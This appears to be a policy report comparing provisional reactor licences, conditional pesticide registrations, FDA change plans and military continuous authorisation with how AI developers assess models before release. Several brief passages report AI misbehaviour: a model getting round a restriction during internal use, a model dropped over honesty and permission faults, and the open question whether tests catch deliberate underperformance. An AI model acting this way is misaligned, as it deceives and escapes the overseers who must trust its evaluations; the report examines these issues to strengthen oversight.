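The US Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975, gave provisional operating licences to 15 power reactors between 1959 and 1971. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the full-term operating license for Oyster Creek* (1991) explains that these licences were meant to provide a period of routine operation in which the operator and the regulator would compare the plant's performance with predictions and settle general concerns raised during licensing. Some of this evidence could come only from running the plant, just as some evidence about an AI model comes only from use.

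The regulator did a good deal of work before issuing such a licence. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Safety Evaluation* (1968) of Oyster Creek covered the plant's design and the consequences of several serious accidents, and concluded that the plant could run without endangering the public. A pressure test in 1967 had revealed a leak in the reactor vessel, and the search for its cause turned up corroded steel parts and bad welds. The staff accepted the repairs, although nobody had yet identified what substance had caused the corrosion. They also limited the plant to 1,600 megawatts of heat. Its design allowed for 1,860 eventually, but the operator would have to apply before exceeding the limit.

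The commission removed the provisional licence from its own regulations in 1970, except for plants whose licensing it had already announced. That exception was still a footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) 40 years later. But the commission made no rule for converting the provisional licences it had already issued.

If a reactor operator applied for a new licence at least 30 days before its provisional one ran out, the provisional licence stayed valid until the regulator reached a decision, with no limit on how long that could take. By 1991 four provisional licences were left, and the NRC wrote that they could "continue indefinitely". The EU has a similar rule for conditional drug licences, but drug companies have to reapply every year, while reactor operators applied once.

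### Oyster Creek, 1969 to 1991

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 1964 | The operator gets a construction permit |
| 9 April 1969 | Provisional licence, with a limit of 1,600 megawatts of heat |
| December 1970 and November 1971 | The regulator raises the limit to 1,690 and then 1,930 megawatts |
| 6 March 1972 | The operator applies for a full licence |
| 1975 | NRC staff stop reviewing such applications |
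| 1977 | The NRC starts the Systematic Evaluation Program for older plants |
| January 1983 | The program's final report on Oyster Creek appears, with some analyses still to come |
| July 1988 | A supplement deals with those analyses |
| 2 July 1991 | The NRC issues the full licence |

The operator applied for a full licence almost three years after receiving the provisional one, so the regulator had presumably extended the provisional licence at least once. Before it had that application to review, the regulator had also raised the limit on power twice, by 21% in total, to more than the 1,860 megawatts that the staff had treated as the plant's ultimate level in 1968. A limit on power is a natural interim safeguard for a reactor, because a core that runs at lower power leaves less heat to remove in an accident.

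In 1975 the NRC staff stopped work on the application because so many unresolved safety questions affected the older plants that they first had to decide what a review should cover. They later based that review mainly on the Systematic Evaluation Program. The NRC's *Issuance of Full-Term Operating License DPR-16* (1991) attributes the long wait to the program and to a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC. The committee had postponed its work until the program was finished.

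The full licence was due to expire on 15 December 2004, so its term was shorter than the 22 years the plant had spent on a provisional licence. The plant closed for good in September 2018, according to the NRC, after 49 years.

In 1991 the NRC's staff listed several matters at Oyster Creek that were still under review, and decided that none of them needed to hold up the full licence. That was a reasonable decision, but it suggests the wait had been longer than necessary. The NRC only needed to judge whether the plant was safe enough with some questions open, and it could probably have done so several years earlier.

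### What the Systematic Evaluation Program found

The program began with 137 safety topics on which requirements had changed since the older plants were new. NRC staff compared ten of these plants with the standards of 1975. Where a plant fell short, they considered its differences as a group and decided which justified new equipment or procedures.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Systematic Evaluation Program* (1979) reports that the NRC's staff expected in January 1978 to need about three years, but by September 1979 they needed at least three more. The committee called the pace "too slow". It also objected that the staff were doing the detailed analysis themselves instead of checking analysis done by the operators. The staff also had no criteria for recognising a significant deficiency. The commissioners were losing track of the program's plan too. In an NRC transcript,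 Chairman Ahearne calls the plan "ever-evolving" and opens the discussion by asking what it is.

The committee's objection about who did the work was sound. An operator with a valid licence lost nothing when the NRC's staff fell behind, and lost little when it was late itself. During Oyster Creek's long refuelling outage in the 1980s, its director, Fiedler, told the NRC that the company would report any delays on program items "with justification and new submittal date".

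Palisades, in Michigan, was the first plant to finish most of the review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the plant's results in *ACRS Report on the Systematic Evaluation Program, Phase II* (1982) and Oyster Creek's in *ACRS Report on the NRC Systematic Evaluation Program Review* (1982).

| | Palisades, May 1982 | Oyster Creek, November 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics reviewed | 90 | 83 |
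| Met current standards, or acceptable on other grounds | 59 | 43 |
| Fell short, wholly or partly | 31 | 38 |
| of which needed no change | 5 | 10 |
| of which needed new equipment or procedures | 17 | about 15 |
| of which still lacked analysis | 9 | 13 |

The figures for Oyster Creek don't account for two topics. The program also left out 24 topics at each plant because the NRC was studying them separately. The committee warned that none of the nine open topics at Palisades was of minor importance to safety and that most would be no easier to resolve than the ones already considered.

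Many of Oyster Creek's shortfalls concerned floods, tornadoes and earthquakes. The staff worried, for instance, that debris from one tornado could disable every system able to cool the reactor after a shutdown, and they wanted at least one such system protected. The operator thought the event too unlikely to guard against. The committee agreed that it was very unlikely, but pointed out that nobody had measured the probability with much certainty. It recommended the protection unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit.

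A summary filed with the NRC (1984) described the designs of the ten plants as having "compared well" with the criteria of the time. Still, 27 of the 137 topics called for a correction at one or more plants. The NRC's *Final Disposition of the Systematic Evaluation Program Lessons-Learned Issues* (1995), published 18 years after the program began, reports what became of those 27 at other older plants. The NRC considered four completely resolved and two of low importance. It had passed the other 21 to its general program for safety issues and had decided that none of them needed immediate action.

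### Whether inspection made up for the missing licence

In the NRC's defence, it kept overseeing Oyster Creek while the plant ran on a provisional licence. The plant had a resident inspector. The regulator amended the plant's licence about 150 times before 1991, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 it required changes there, as it did at other plants. The plant was shut from February 1983 to October 1984 for refuelling and improvements, and the operator counted about 11,500 maintenance jobs and modifications.

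The NRC also punished violations. In 1987 it fined the operator because staff had held two safety valves open for about three hours. That September, control-room staff broke a safety limit, and part of a paper record of the alarms was destroyed afterwards. The operator took all five people on the shift off licensed duties and later reinstated three. The plant did not produce electricity again until late November, after the NRC had authorised a restart. A full licence would have added little to these powers, and orders issued under the provisional licence carried over to the full one.

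This defence is right about the plant's daily operation, but it doesn't address the open question of whether the licence required enough. Inspectors mostly check whether a plant obeys its licence, so nobody could fine Oyster Creek for weak tornado protection that had been acceptable when the plant was built.

In the most telling example, the staff applied current methods to certain accidents and calculated thyroid doses "considerably in excess" of the limits for siting a reactor. The remedy was a tighter limit on radioactive iodine in the cooling water, which needed no new equipment. By then the plant had been running for 13 years. If the review had roughly kept to its original schedule, the staff could probably have imposed that limit much sooner.

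Monitoring an AI model during internal use can likewise catch the model getting round a restriction, as it did with Mythos Preview, but it can't show whether the developer chose the right restrictions or capability threshold. The defence also relies on a regulator that can inspect a plant and keep it shut. California's Office of Emergency Services has neither power over AI developers. The EU's AI Office has comparable powers on paper, but only a few dozen people to evaluate models.

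### Registering a pesticide with data missing

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it in the United States. Normally the company first supplies all the required health and environmental studies. The law also allows a conditional registration with some data missing, on any of the grounds described in *Pesticides* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

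| Ground | What EPA has to find |
|---|---|
| The product is nearly identical to one already registered | Approval won't significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm to the environment |
| A registered pesticide gets a new use | The data on the new use are satisfactory, and the risk won't significantly increase |
| The product contains a new active ingredient | The company has not had time to produce the data since EPA began requiring them; use in the meantime won't cause unreasonable harm; and it is in the public interest |

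EPA sends the company a list of the missing studies with a deadline for each. Companies typically get one to four years.

The timing condition for new ingredients is sensible, and the drug rules lack it. A company can't skip a study that it had time to do. The same condition for AI would excuse a developer that lacked results from a test introduced last month, but not a developer that started a familiar test too late.

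### The missing records

When GAO reviewed the system between 2011 and 2013, it found that EPA could not provide reliable figures on how many conditional registrations there were, how old they were, how many companies had missed their deadlines, or in how many cases data had arrived but nobody had reviewed them. It also found that a product could stay on sale for years without EPA receiving or reviewing the missing studies.

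According to the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, about 11,000 of the more than 16,000 pesticides on the market in 2010 were conditionally registered. That figure was almost certainly too high, because EPA's database did not let staff change a product from conditional to unconditional once the company had met its obligations. Staff had also entered products as conditional for the wrong reasons, such as when a product only needed a new label. These faults also cast doubt on an environmental group's claim that some products had been conditional for 20 years or more.

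EPA had no automatic alert for a missed deadline. Its staff usually discovered missing data when a company applied for some other change to its registration, so a company that requested no changes was less likely to hear from the agency. *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013) notes that GAO first criticised the record-keeping in 1986.

EPA replied that its 2012 review had found no effect on the safety of the products. In April 2014 it supported this with a table of the active ingredients conditionally registered since fiscal year 2000. EPA said that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data and that it had finished reviewing the data (AgroPages, *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page*, 2014).

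This is fairly good evidence that most companies met their obligations for new ingredients, where the uncertainty is greatest. But EPA published it only after the audit, and it doesn't cover the thousands of registrations for similar products and new uses. *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, from NRDC, an environmental group that had campaigned on the issue, mentions two exceptions, foramsulfuron and acetamiprid, which GAO had singled out for poor follow-up.

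EPA took longer to fix its tracking of the studies than the studies were supposed to take. It gave its staff new instructions on record-keeping in 2013, but GAO did not confirm that an automated tracking system was in place until June 2024. By then EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients and used it much less overall.

Keeping a list of unfinished studies and their due dates takes little effort. The AI industry has no such public list, so outsiders can't tell when promised tests, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, are late.

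### Flubendiamide, 2008 to 2016

Flubendiamide kills caterpillars on crops such as almonds, cotton and soybeans. EPA registered it conditionally in 2008, although the agency already suspected that the chemical would build up in ponds and streams and harm the small bottom-dwelling animals that fish eat. The makers, Bayer and Nichino, had to supply further studies. They also made the unusual commitment to request cancellation within a week if EPA concluded from the new evidence that the pesticide caused unreasonable harm.

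EPA reached that conclusion in January 2016, and Bayer refused to withdraw the product. The company argued that EPA had relied on computer models that exaggerated the danger, and that the condition was unlawful because it denied Bayer the full hearing a manufacturer normally gets before losing a registration.

On 1 March EPA gave notice that it would cancel the registration for breach of the condition. Such a cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless the company asks for a hearing. The law allows 75 days for the hearing, which covers little more than whether the company met the condition and what should happen to existing stocks. An administrative judge ruled for EPA in June, and the agency's appeals board upheld the cancellation at the end of July.

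Bayer refused to keep its promise to withdraw flubendiamide, but the promise still shortened the dispute. The final decision came less than six months after Bayer's refusal, whereas Makena was removed 30 months after its withdrawal was proposed. The judge did not have to decide how harmful flubendiamide was. Bayer had also sold the pesticide for years under a condition it now called unlawful, which made its complaint hard to sympathise with.

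A fair objection to this arrangement is that the agency that wrote the condition also decided when the evidence had met it, and the company could not properly contest the science. A condition tied to a measured result, such as a set concentration in pond water, would have left less to the agency's opinion, and Bayer would have known in 2008 what it was agreeing to. AI developers could likewise state, before a study starts, which result would make them restrict the model.

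The condition did not make EPA act faster, though. Flubendiamide was on the market for almost eight years before the cancellation, and during that time wildlife bore the risk while the makers earned money from sales.

### Permits that lapse and permits that continue

Some permits expire on a set date unless the regulator renews them, while others stay in force until the regulator acts. Oyster Creek's provisional licence was the second kind once the operator had applied for a full one. Conditional pesticide registrations worked the same way in practice because EPA often didn't notice a missed deadline.

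| | What happened at the deadline | What silence from the regulator meant | Who bore the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional reactor licence | The licence stayed valid if the operator had applied in time | Continue | People living near the plant |
| Conditional pesticide registration | Usually nothing, until EPA noticed | Continue | People and wildlife exposed to the product |
| Flubendiamide, before EPA's notice | The makers' promise applied only once EPA had found harm | Continue | Wildlife in ponds and streams |
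| Flubendiamide, after EPA's notice | Cancellation after 30 days, unless the makers asked for a hearing | Stop, if the makers were silent too | The makers |

Many people could have been harmed at Oyster Creek, and they had no say in how long the review took. The Atomic Energy Commission had projected that about 31,000 people would be living within five miles of the plant in the summer of 1986.

There is a decent case for letting permits continue. An operator that has applied on time and answered every question shouldn't lose its plant because the agency is short of staff, and its customers shouldn't lose their electricity. An automatic shutdown could also backfire, because a regulator with an unfinished review would be under great pressure to approve the plant anyway as the deadline approached.

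The reactor rule treated all delays alike, whoever caused them. The licence stayed in force in 1975, when the NRC's staff were behind, and in 1982, when they were waiting for the operator's analyses on 13 topics. A fairer rule would keep a permit in force while the regulator considers a complete application, and let it lapse if the company misses a deadline. OpenAI's June proposal for federal law goes further than the reactor rule because it would count the government's silence as permission even before a model had reached the public.

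The NRC did include a rule in Oyster Creek's full licence that keeps the reactor shut unless its staff approve a restart. The rule concerns the spargers, pipes that would spray water onto the core in an emergency, which had a history of cracking. The operator has to inspect them at least every 24 months and get the staff's permission to restart the reactor after each refuelling. If the staff don't reply, the plant stays shut. This disrupts the operator relatively little because the reactor is already off for refuelling. AI developers have similar natural pauses, for example before they open a model to more of their staff or let it work unattended for longer.

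Operation can also continue at a reduced level until the assessment is finished. Under a separate arrangement for temporary operating licences, the U.S. Code limited a new reactor to 5% of its full power at first, and the operator had to petition for each higher level. The operator could apply for the first licence only after the main safety and environmental reviews were on file. A plant at 5% power poses less danger, and it earns so little that its owner has a strong reason to help finish the assessment. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a tight limit on who can use it or what it may do without supervision, which the developer could loosen only as the missing results came in.

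## Software that changes faster than it can be reviewed

The nuclear regulator amended Oyster Creek's licence about 150 times in 22 years, roughly seven times a year. A software team can make seven changes in a week, and no agency could review each one. Two parts of the US government have responded by giving approval earlier. The FDA can approve a list of future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The Defense Department can approve a team's methods and its live monitoring, and the team can then release software without asking each time.

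### Approving a medical device's future changes

Medical software that uses AI often improves when its maker retrains it on new data. Ordinarily, the maker has to file a new application with the FDA before any change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker skip that step for changes it can describe in advance. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022.

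FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will reach every device or only some hospitals.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and roll it out. It also fixes the result that a new version must achieve.
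- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). In a summary for device companies, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that a plan covers a change only if the maker carries it out exactly as planned.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it flags. FDA leaves the percentages blank, so the numbers here are invented.

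Suppose the original software flags 88% of misplaced tubes. The plan requires a retrained version to flag at least 92% on X-rays it has never seen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 88%. The maker tests the new version on 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes, and it flags 372 of them, or 93%. The interval runs from about 90% to 95%, so the maker can update the label, tell users and ship. If the maker had tested only 100 such X-rays and the software had flagged 93, the interval would have run from about 86% to 97%, and the new version would have failed despite the same score. A sensible plan would also limit false alarms, because software could catch every misplaced tube by flagging every X-ray.

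The maker commits to these numbers before it sees any results. To lower a limit later, it will generally need a new application, because the FDA treats a change to the plan as a significant change to the device. Anthropic, by contrast, could revise its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 without anyone's permission.

### What falls outside a plan

The planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use. FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Its examples show where the line falls:

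| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs, even with equal accuracy |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on phones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients | The same improvement, if the maker had to change the reference standard used to test it |
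| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |

If a maker departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. FDA can then seek a seizure or a court order.

Of these examples, the intensive-care monitor most resembles a frontier model. Its maker retrained it to detect instability better and found that it could now also predict instability. The plan had no method for testing predictions, so FDA would require a new application. But in the example the maker wants to advertise the new ability. Device regulation depends heavily on what a maker says its product is for, and no AI developer will advertise that its model can help with a biological weapon. A rule for frontier models would have to apply as soon as the developer found such an ability, whether or not it planned to market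 that ability.

### Few makers have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked for these plans among the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had one. Public documents for 72% of the plans mentioned all four things the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

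The figure is low partly because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. Writing a plan is also a lot of work, and lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate the time it takes. The researchers concluded that other, unidentified barriers remain. One may be that, before the first version is on the market, a company has to know what it will later want to improve. That would be much harder for a general-purpose model than for software that reads one kind of X-ray.

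The FDA still prefers predetermined change control plans to exemptions from review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* notes that the agency recently refused a petition seeking a review exemption for software that helps radiologists detect disease.

### Generative AI tests the idea

FDA has begun to ask whether its approach suits devices built on generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. In August 2026 it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the difficulty is that these devices accept open-ended questions, perform several tasks and may answer similar questions differently.

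A medical device built on another company's AI model can change without its maker doing anything, because the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Google, may update the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options FDA is considering for such changes. They range from having the maker only record the change in its own files to requiring FDA's authorisation first. Change control plans are one option in between.

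FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. As part of that monitoring, a modified device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities", according to FDA's discussion paper as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Repeating the original tests would show whether the device had become worse at its job, but it is a poor way to discover a new ability.

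Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA's paper does not explain how a maker should decide what counts as a passing result when a device's answers vary and the device may be changing continuously. She argues that this question should come before any discussion of test methods. She also doubts that FDA will readily accept monitoring as a substitute for evidence. The agency has suggested this before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

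### Permission to run a government system

Before a US government agency puts an information system into service, a senior official normally has to accept its security risks by granting an authorisation to operate. If the system has serious weaknesses that the agency can't fix at once, the official may grant the authorisation with conditions. The system's team also keeps a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known weaknesses with a planned fix and a date for each.

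An ordinary authorisation assesses a system at one point in time, and the team must repeat the process to renew it. MeriTalk reports that many defence agencies call authorisation the longest step in developing and deploying software. DoD's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo from the department's security chief, admits that existing practice focuses on getting systems authorised and "falls short" in monitoring them afterwards.

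The memo introduced continuous authorisation, which lets an approved team release new software whenever it meets risk limits set beforehand. DoD's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* lists what the team has to prove:

| The team must be able to | Evidence |
|---|---|
| See the state of its security controls | A live dashboard, automatic alerts, and a schedule for checks that people do by hand |
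| Respond to attacks as they happen | A certified security provider, a tested response plan, and an outside penetration test within 90 days and then every year |
| Control how it builds software | An approved development platform, automatic security tests, and a list of the components in each product |

Assessors also interview staff and check that they know the platform and its procedures. The system must already have an ordinary authorisation with no "High" or "Very High" findings, so a team can't use continuous authorisation to avoid dealing with serious known weaknesses. The department's chief information security officer makes the decision after hearing from the system's authorising official and the security chief of the system's branch of the department.

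A continuous authorisation has no expiry date and lasts as long as the live data show an acceptable level of risk. If an alert goes beyond the agreed limits, the security provider or an assessor can start a review, and the chief information security officer may revoke the authorisation. Other grounds for revoking it include a bad result from outside assessors, a security incident caused by careless practice, and a decision by the department to tolerate less risk.

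After revocation, the system can keep running under its ordinary authorisation if the original official approves, and the team loses only the right to release continuously. Officials should find that much easier to order than a shutdown. The FDA had no such middle option for Makena, which could only stay on the market or be withdrawn.

The rules require a team to record critical and moderate weaknesses when it discovers them, but allow it to fix them "within a timeframe acceptable to the AO", the authorising official. An official who badly needs the system could accept a long delay.

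### Why a new frontier model doesn't fit

Both systems rely on someone being able to set limits on a change before it happens. The FDA limits which changes are allowed by listing them in advance. The Defense Department lets a team write whatever software it likes, but its assessors have an established catalogue of security controls that should apply to all of it. Any new flaw in an update will usually be of a familiar kind.

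The developer of a new frontier model chooses how much computing and data to use, but has to test the model to find out what it can do. If Anthropic had written a change control plan in May 2025 for the successors of Claude Opus 4, the plan would probably not have covered the most dangerous ability of Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time.

A developer could instead limit how much the inputs to training may grow between assessments, as Anthropic's old rule on effective compute did, or rely on a safety margin, as Google does with its alert thresholds. But both methods depend on an accurate estimate of how fast the model's abilities grow, and they cover only the abilities the developer measures.

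Approving the developer's process would help when there are too few assessors to examine every model, and it would reward companies that invest in good testing. But nobody yet knows which process reliably produces a safe model. The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, for example, missed the model's most worrying behaviour. An AI assessor would have to judge whether a developer's tests can detect a model that deliberately performs badly. Researchers have not settled that question, so the job is harder than a security assessor's check that a team has installed a known control.

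The Defense Department also suffers much of the harm if one of its systems fails, which gives it a reason to be strict. An AI company that approved its own process would impose the risk mostly on other people. An American developer that lost its continuous permission would have no ordinary permission to return to, since no US law requires government approval before a release.

### Where the methods could work

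The assumption is much more plausible for the filters around a model. Anthropic's classifiers closely resemble the feeding-tube software, and they need quick retraining after someone discovers a jailbreak. A full review would let the jailbreak keep working for longer. A plan could require each new version to block the new jailbreak, catch at least as many harmful exchanges from a stored set as the previous version did, and refuse no more than a fixed share of harmless requests. If the new version failed in use, the developer would restore the old one. The stored set would contain only known attacks, so outsiders would still have to look for others.

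Small updates to a known model are a harder case. GPT-6.1 Astra's version number suggested a modest change, but OpenAI dropped the model over its behaviour. OpenAI had tests for honesty and for staying within permissions. A plan could have caught the problem without anyone predicting it, just by requiring that an update score no worse than GPT-6 Astra on either.

When updates are frequent, it matters which earlier version each one is compared with. Suppose a plan lets each update score up to two points higher than the previous version on a test of hacking ability. Five updates could add ten points without breaking the rule. If the developer instead compares every update with the last fully assessed model, the total increase can't exceed two points. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the maker likewise has to compare each retrained version with the original device. The EU Code's "similarly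 safe or safer" rule also uses a reference model, though companies have some freedom in choosing it.

A plan for model updates should exclude changes that give the model more power to act, even if its weights stay the same. Adding a tool that lets a model work unattended for days is like taking skin-lesion software that doctors use and selling it to patients. The software may be no less accurate, but someone is less likely to notice a mistake.

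For changes that do qualify, the developer could first use "shadow deployment", FDA's term in its discussion paper for running a device alongside real care without affecting it. An AI developer could similarly run an updated agent on copies of real tasks and block its actions, much as OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra.

A plan can state what happens if the model gains an ability nobody anticipated. Testers would have to look for new abilities as well as repeat the old tests. If they found one, the plan would no longer apply, and the developer would have to complete a full assessment before releasing the update. The FDA's rule for the monitor that learned to predict instability has nearly the same effect.

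A more immediate use of continuous authorisation is checking that safeguards are running. A dashboard covering every route to the model could have shown on the first day that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms. But the faulty setting had also stopped the filters from keeping records, so the dashboard would have had to raise an alarm when data was missing.

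## How the cases compare, and how long an assessment may lag

In most of these cases, people used a product while part of its assessment was missing. The limits that applied in the meantime varied widely, and so did what happened when the missing part was late.

| Case | What was unfinished | Limits meanwhile | What outsiders learned | Deadline | What happened | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
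| OpenAI's deep research | Safety report, some checks | Pro subscribers only | A "Medium" rating | Before wider access | Report on day 23 | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety report, perhaps some tests | An "experimental" label | That tests had taken place | None | Detailed results on day 34 | Google |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Safety report, perhaps tests | Unclear | Almost nothing | None | Report dated day 42 | xAI |
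| Claude Opus 4 | Whether it could help make weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Full system card | None | Safeguards became permanent | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Judgement on all models together | Existing safeguards | System cards | Three to six months | August report on time | Anthropic |
| EU interim report | Full evidence for the AI Office | Company must already find the risk acceptable | Little, for the public | 15 business days | No known use | Company or Commission |
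| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework allows | Set by the company | Summary of assessments | Release day, for the summary | Fines possible | Company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing decisive; results were bad | No release | Two faults, few data | None | OpenAI dropped it | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's release pause | Filters against misuse | No general release of new frontier models | Reasons, but no measurable standard | None | Still in force on 30 November | Anthropic |
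| Makena | Confirming trial | Prescription for one group | That approval was conditional | Agreed trial date | Trial years late, drug stayed on sale | FDA, after a hearing |
| EU conditional drug licence | Listed studies | Yearly renewal | Public list with dates | One per study | Regulators often extended it | European Commission |
| Oyster Creek | Review for a full licence | Power limit, raised twice | Safety evaluation | 18 months at most | Licence ran on, 22 years in all | Nuclear regulator |
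| US pesticides | Listed studies | Approved uses only | Little about late studies | One to four years | Often nothing | EPA |
| Flubendiamide | Studies of harm in water | Makers' promise to withdraw | The condition | A week after EPA found harm | Makers refused; cancelled in six months | EPA |
| FDA change plans | Exact future versions | Listed changes, fixed test results | Often a summary of the plan | Before each update | A version that fails can't ship | Maker or FDA |
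| Continuous authorisation | Review of each update | Risk limits, live monitoring | Live data, for officials | None | Team can lose the right to release continuously | Defense Department |

### What the better-working cases have in common

Deadlines alone did little. The makers of Makena and of many pesticides had deadlines for their missing studies, but the products stayed on sale after those deadlines passed. Deadlines worked better when missing one had an automatic consequence. A retrained medical device that misses its target can't ship under its plan. EPA's cancellation of flubendiamide would have taken effect after 30 days if the makers had not asked for a hearing. In both cases, the company that wanted to continue had a reason to hurry.

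The limits worked best when they targeted the risk that had not been fully assessed. Anthropic did not know how much Opus 4 could help with a biological weapon, so it filtered questions about biological weapons. Google's "experimental" label did not restrict what users could get from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Opus 4 also shows that an assessment needs a deadline even when the limit is good, because the public never got a clear answer about that model.

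The last column shows the main difference between AI and the other industries. Regulators had permitted the use of the drug, the reactor and the pesticide, so they could withdraw that permission. In most of the AI cases, the developer set the condition, judged whether it had met the condition, and decided what to do if it hadn't.

A company can switch off an AI model on its own computers within hours and switch it back on if the assessment result is good. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Closing a reactor or withdrawing a drug costs far more and is harder to undo, which is partly why regulators hesitate to do it. A rule that automatically suspends use at a deadline would therefore cost less for a hosted AI model than for almost anything else in the table.

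Speed works against them, however, because an AI developer may have replaced a model before its assessors finish.

### The arithmetic of lag and interval

If a developer releases a model every T days and each model's assessment stays open for L days (the assessment lag), an average of L/T assessments are open at once. This follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues, under which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. Here the arrival rate is 1/T models a day and the average stay is L days.

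If releases are evenly spaced, L/T is also the share of a model's time as the developer's newest that passes before its assessment is complete, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Example | Lag | Interval | Open at once | Newest model unassessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use of the EU's reporting extension | 21 days | 60 days | 0.35 | 35% of the time |
| A slow assessment with frequent releases | 90 days | 45 days | 2 | Always |
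| The longest wait for an Anthropic Risk Report | 213 days | 60 days | 3.6 | Always |

In the EU example, 15 business days come to about 21 calendar days. The company has finished its own assessment by then, so the 35% is the share of time when the AI Office lacks the full evidence. In the 90-day example, the assessment of a model finishes on the day its second successor comes out, so whenever customers use the developer's newest model, its assessment is unfinished.

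The 213 days follow from the coverage date and the six-month limit in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic released a model on 16 July, a day after the August 2026 report's coverage date, and judged that it needed no separate analysis, the model might not appear in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, 213 days later. It would probably have a system card long before that. The gap could be longer for a model that stays inside the company, because Risk Reports don't have to cover every internal model.

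These formulas assume that assessors keep up. If they complete fewer models than the developer releases, the backlog grows without limit. Suppose one team needs 60 days per model and a new model arrives every 45 days. The first model gets its result after 60 days, and each later model waits 15 days longer than the one before it. The eighth model comes out on day 315 and gets its result on day 480, a lag of 165 days. The developer could still truthfully say that an assessment takes 60 days. A second team would prevent the backlog, because each team would then get a model only every 90 days.

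Another remedy is to assess similar models together. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows one Model Report for several models if one model's assessment makes sense only with reference to the others. Anthropic suggests that a developer might provide a single analysis for a broad category of models. Grouping saves work when the models are similar, but a group result may hide a model that behaves differently.

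A late assessment can still be useful if people keep using the model after its successor arrives. endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays supported, lists 11 December 2026 as the day OpenAI will shut off GPT-5 for developers, 491 days after its release. An assessment finished 90 days after release would be available for more than four-fifths of that period. Google retires some models much faster (Google, 2026). It shut down its preview of Gemini 3 Pro after 111 days and redirected requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days, again redirecting requests automatically. An assessment of 3.7 Flash finished two months after release would have reached customers after Google had already switched them to another model.

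### How often the companies release

The table below covers each company's leading general-purpose models from spring 2025 to November 2026. The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date and record when developers could first use a model through OpenAI's programming interface. Most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Company | Models counted | Days between releases | Average |
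|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 113, 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 60 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon | 238, 93, 223 | 185 |

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, took the short gap before GPT-5.5 as a sign of fierce competition. Goldman put the gap at six weeks, but it was seven by the release dates. OpenAI had left a shorter gap before, releasing GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1.

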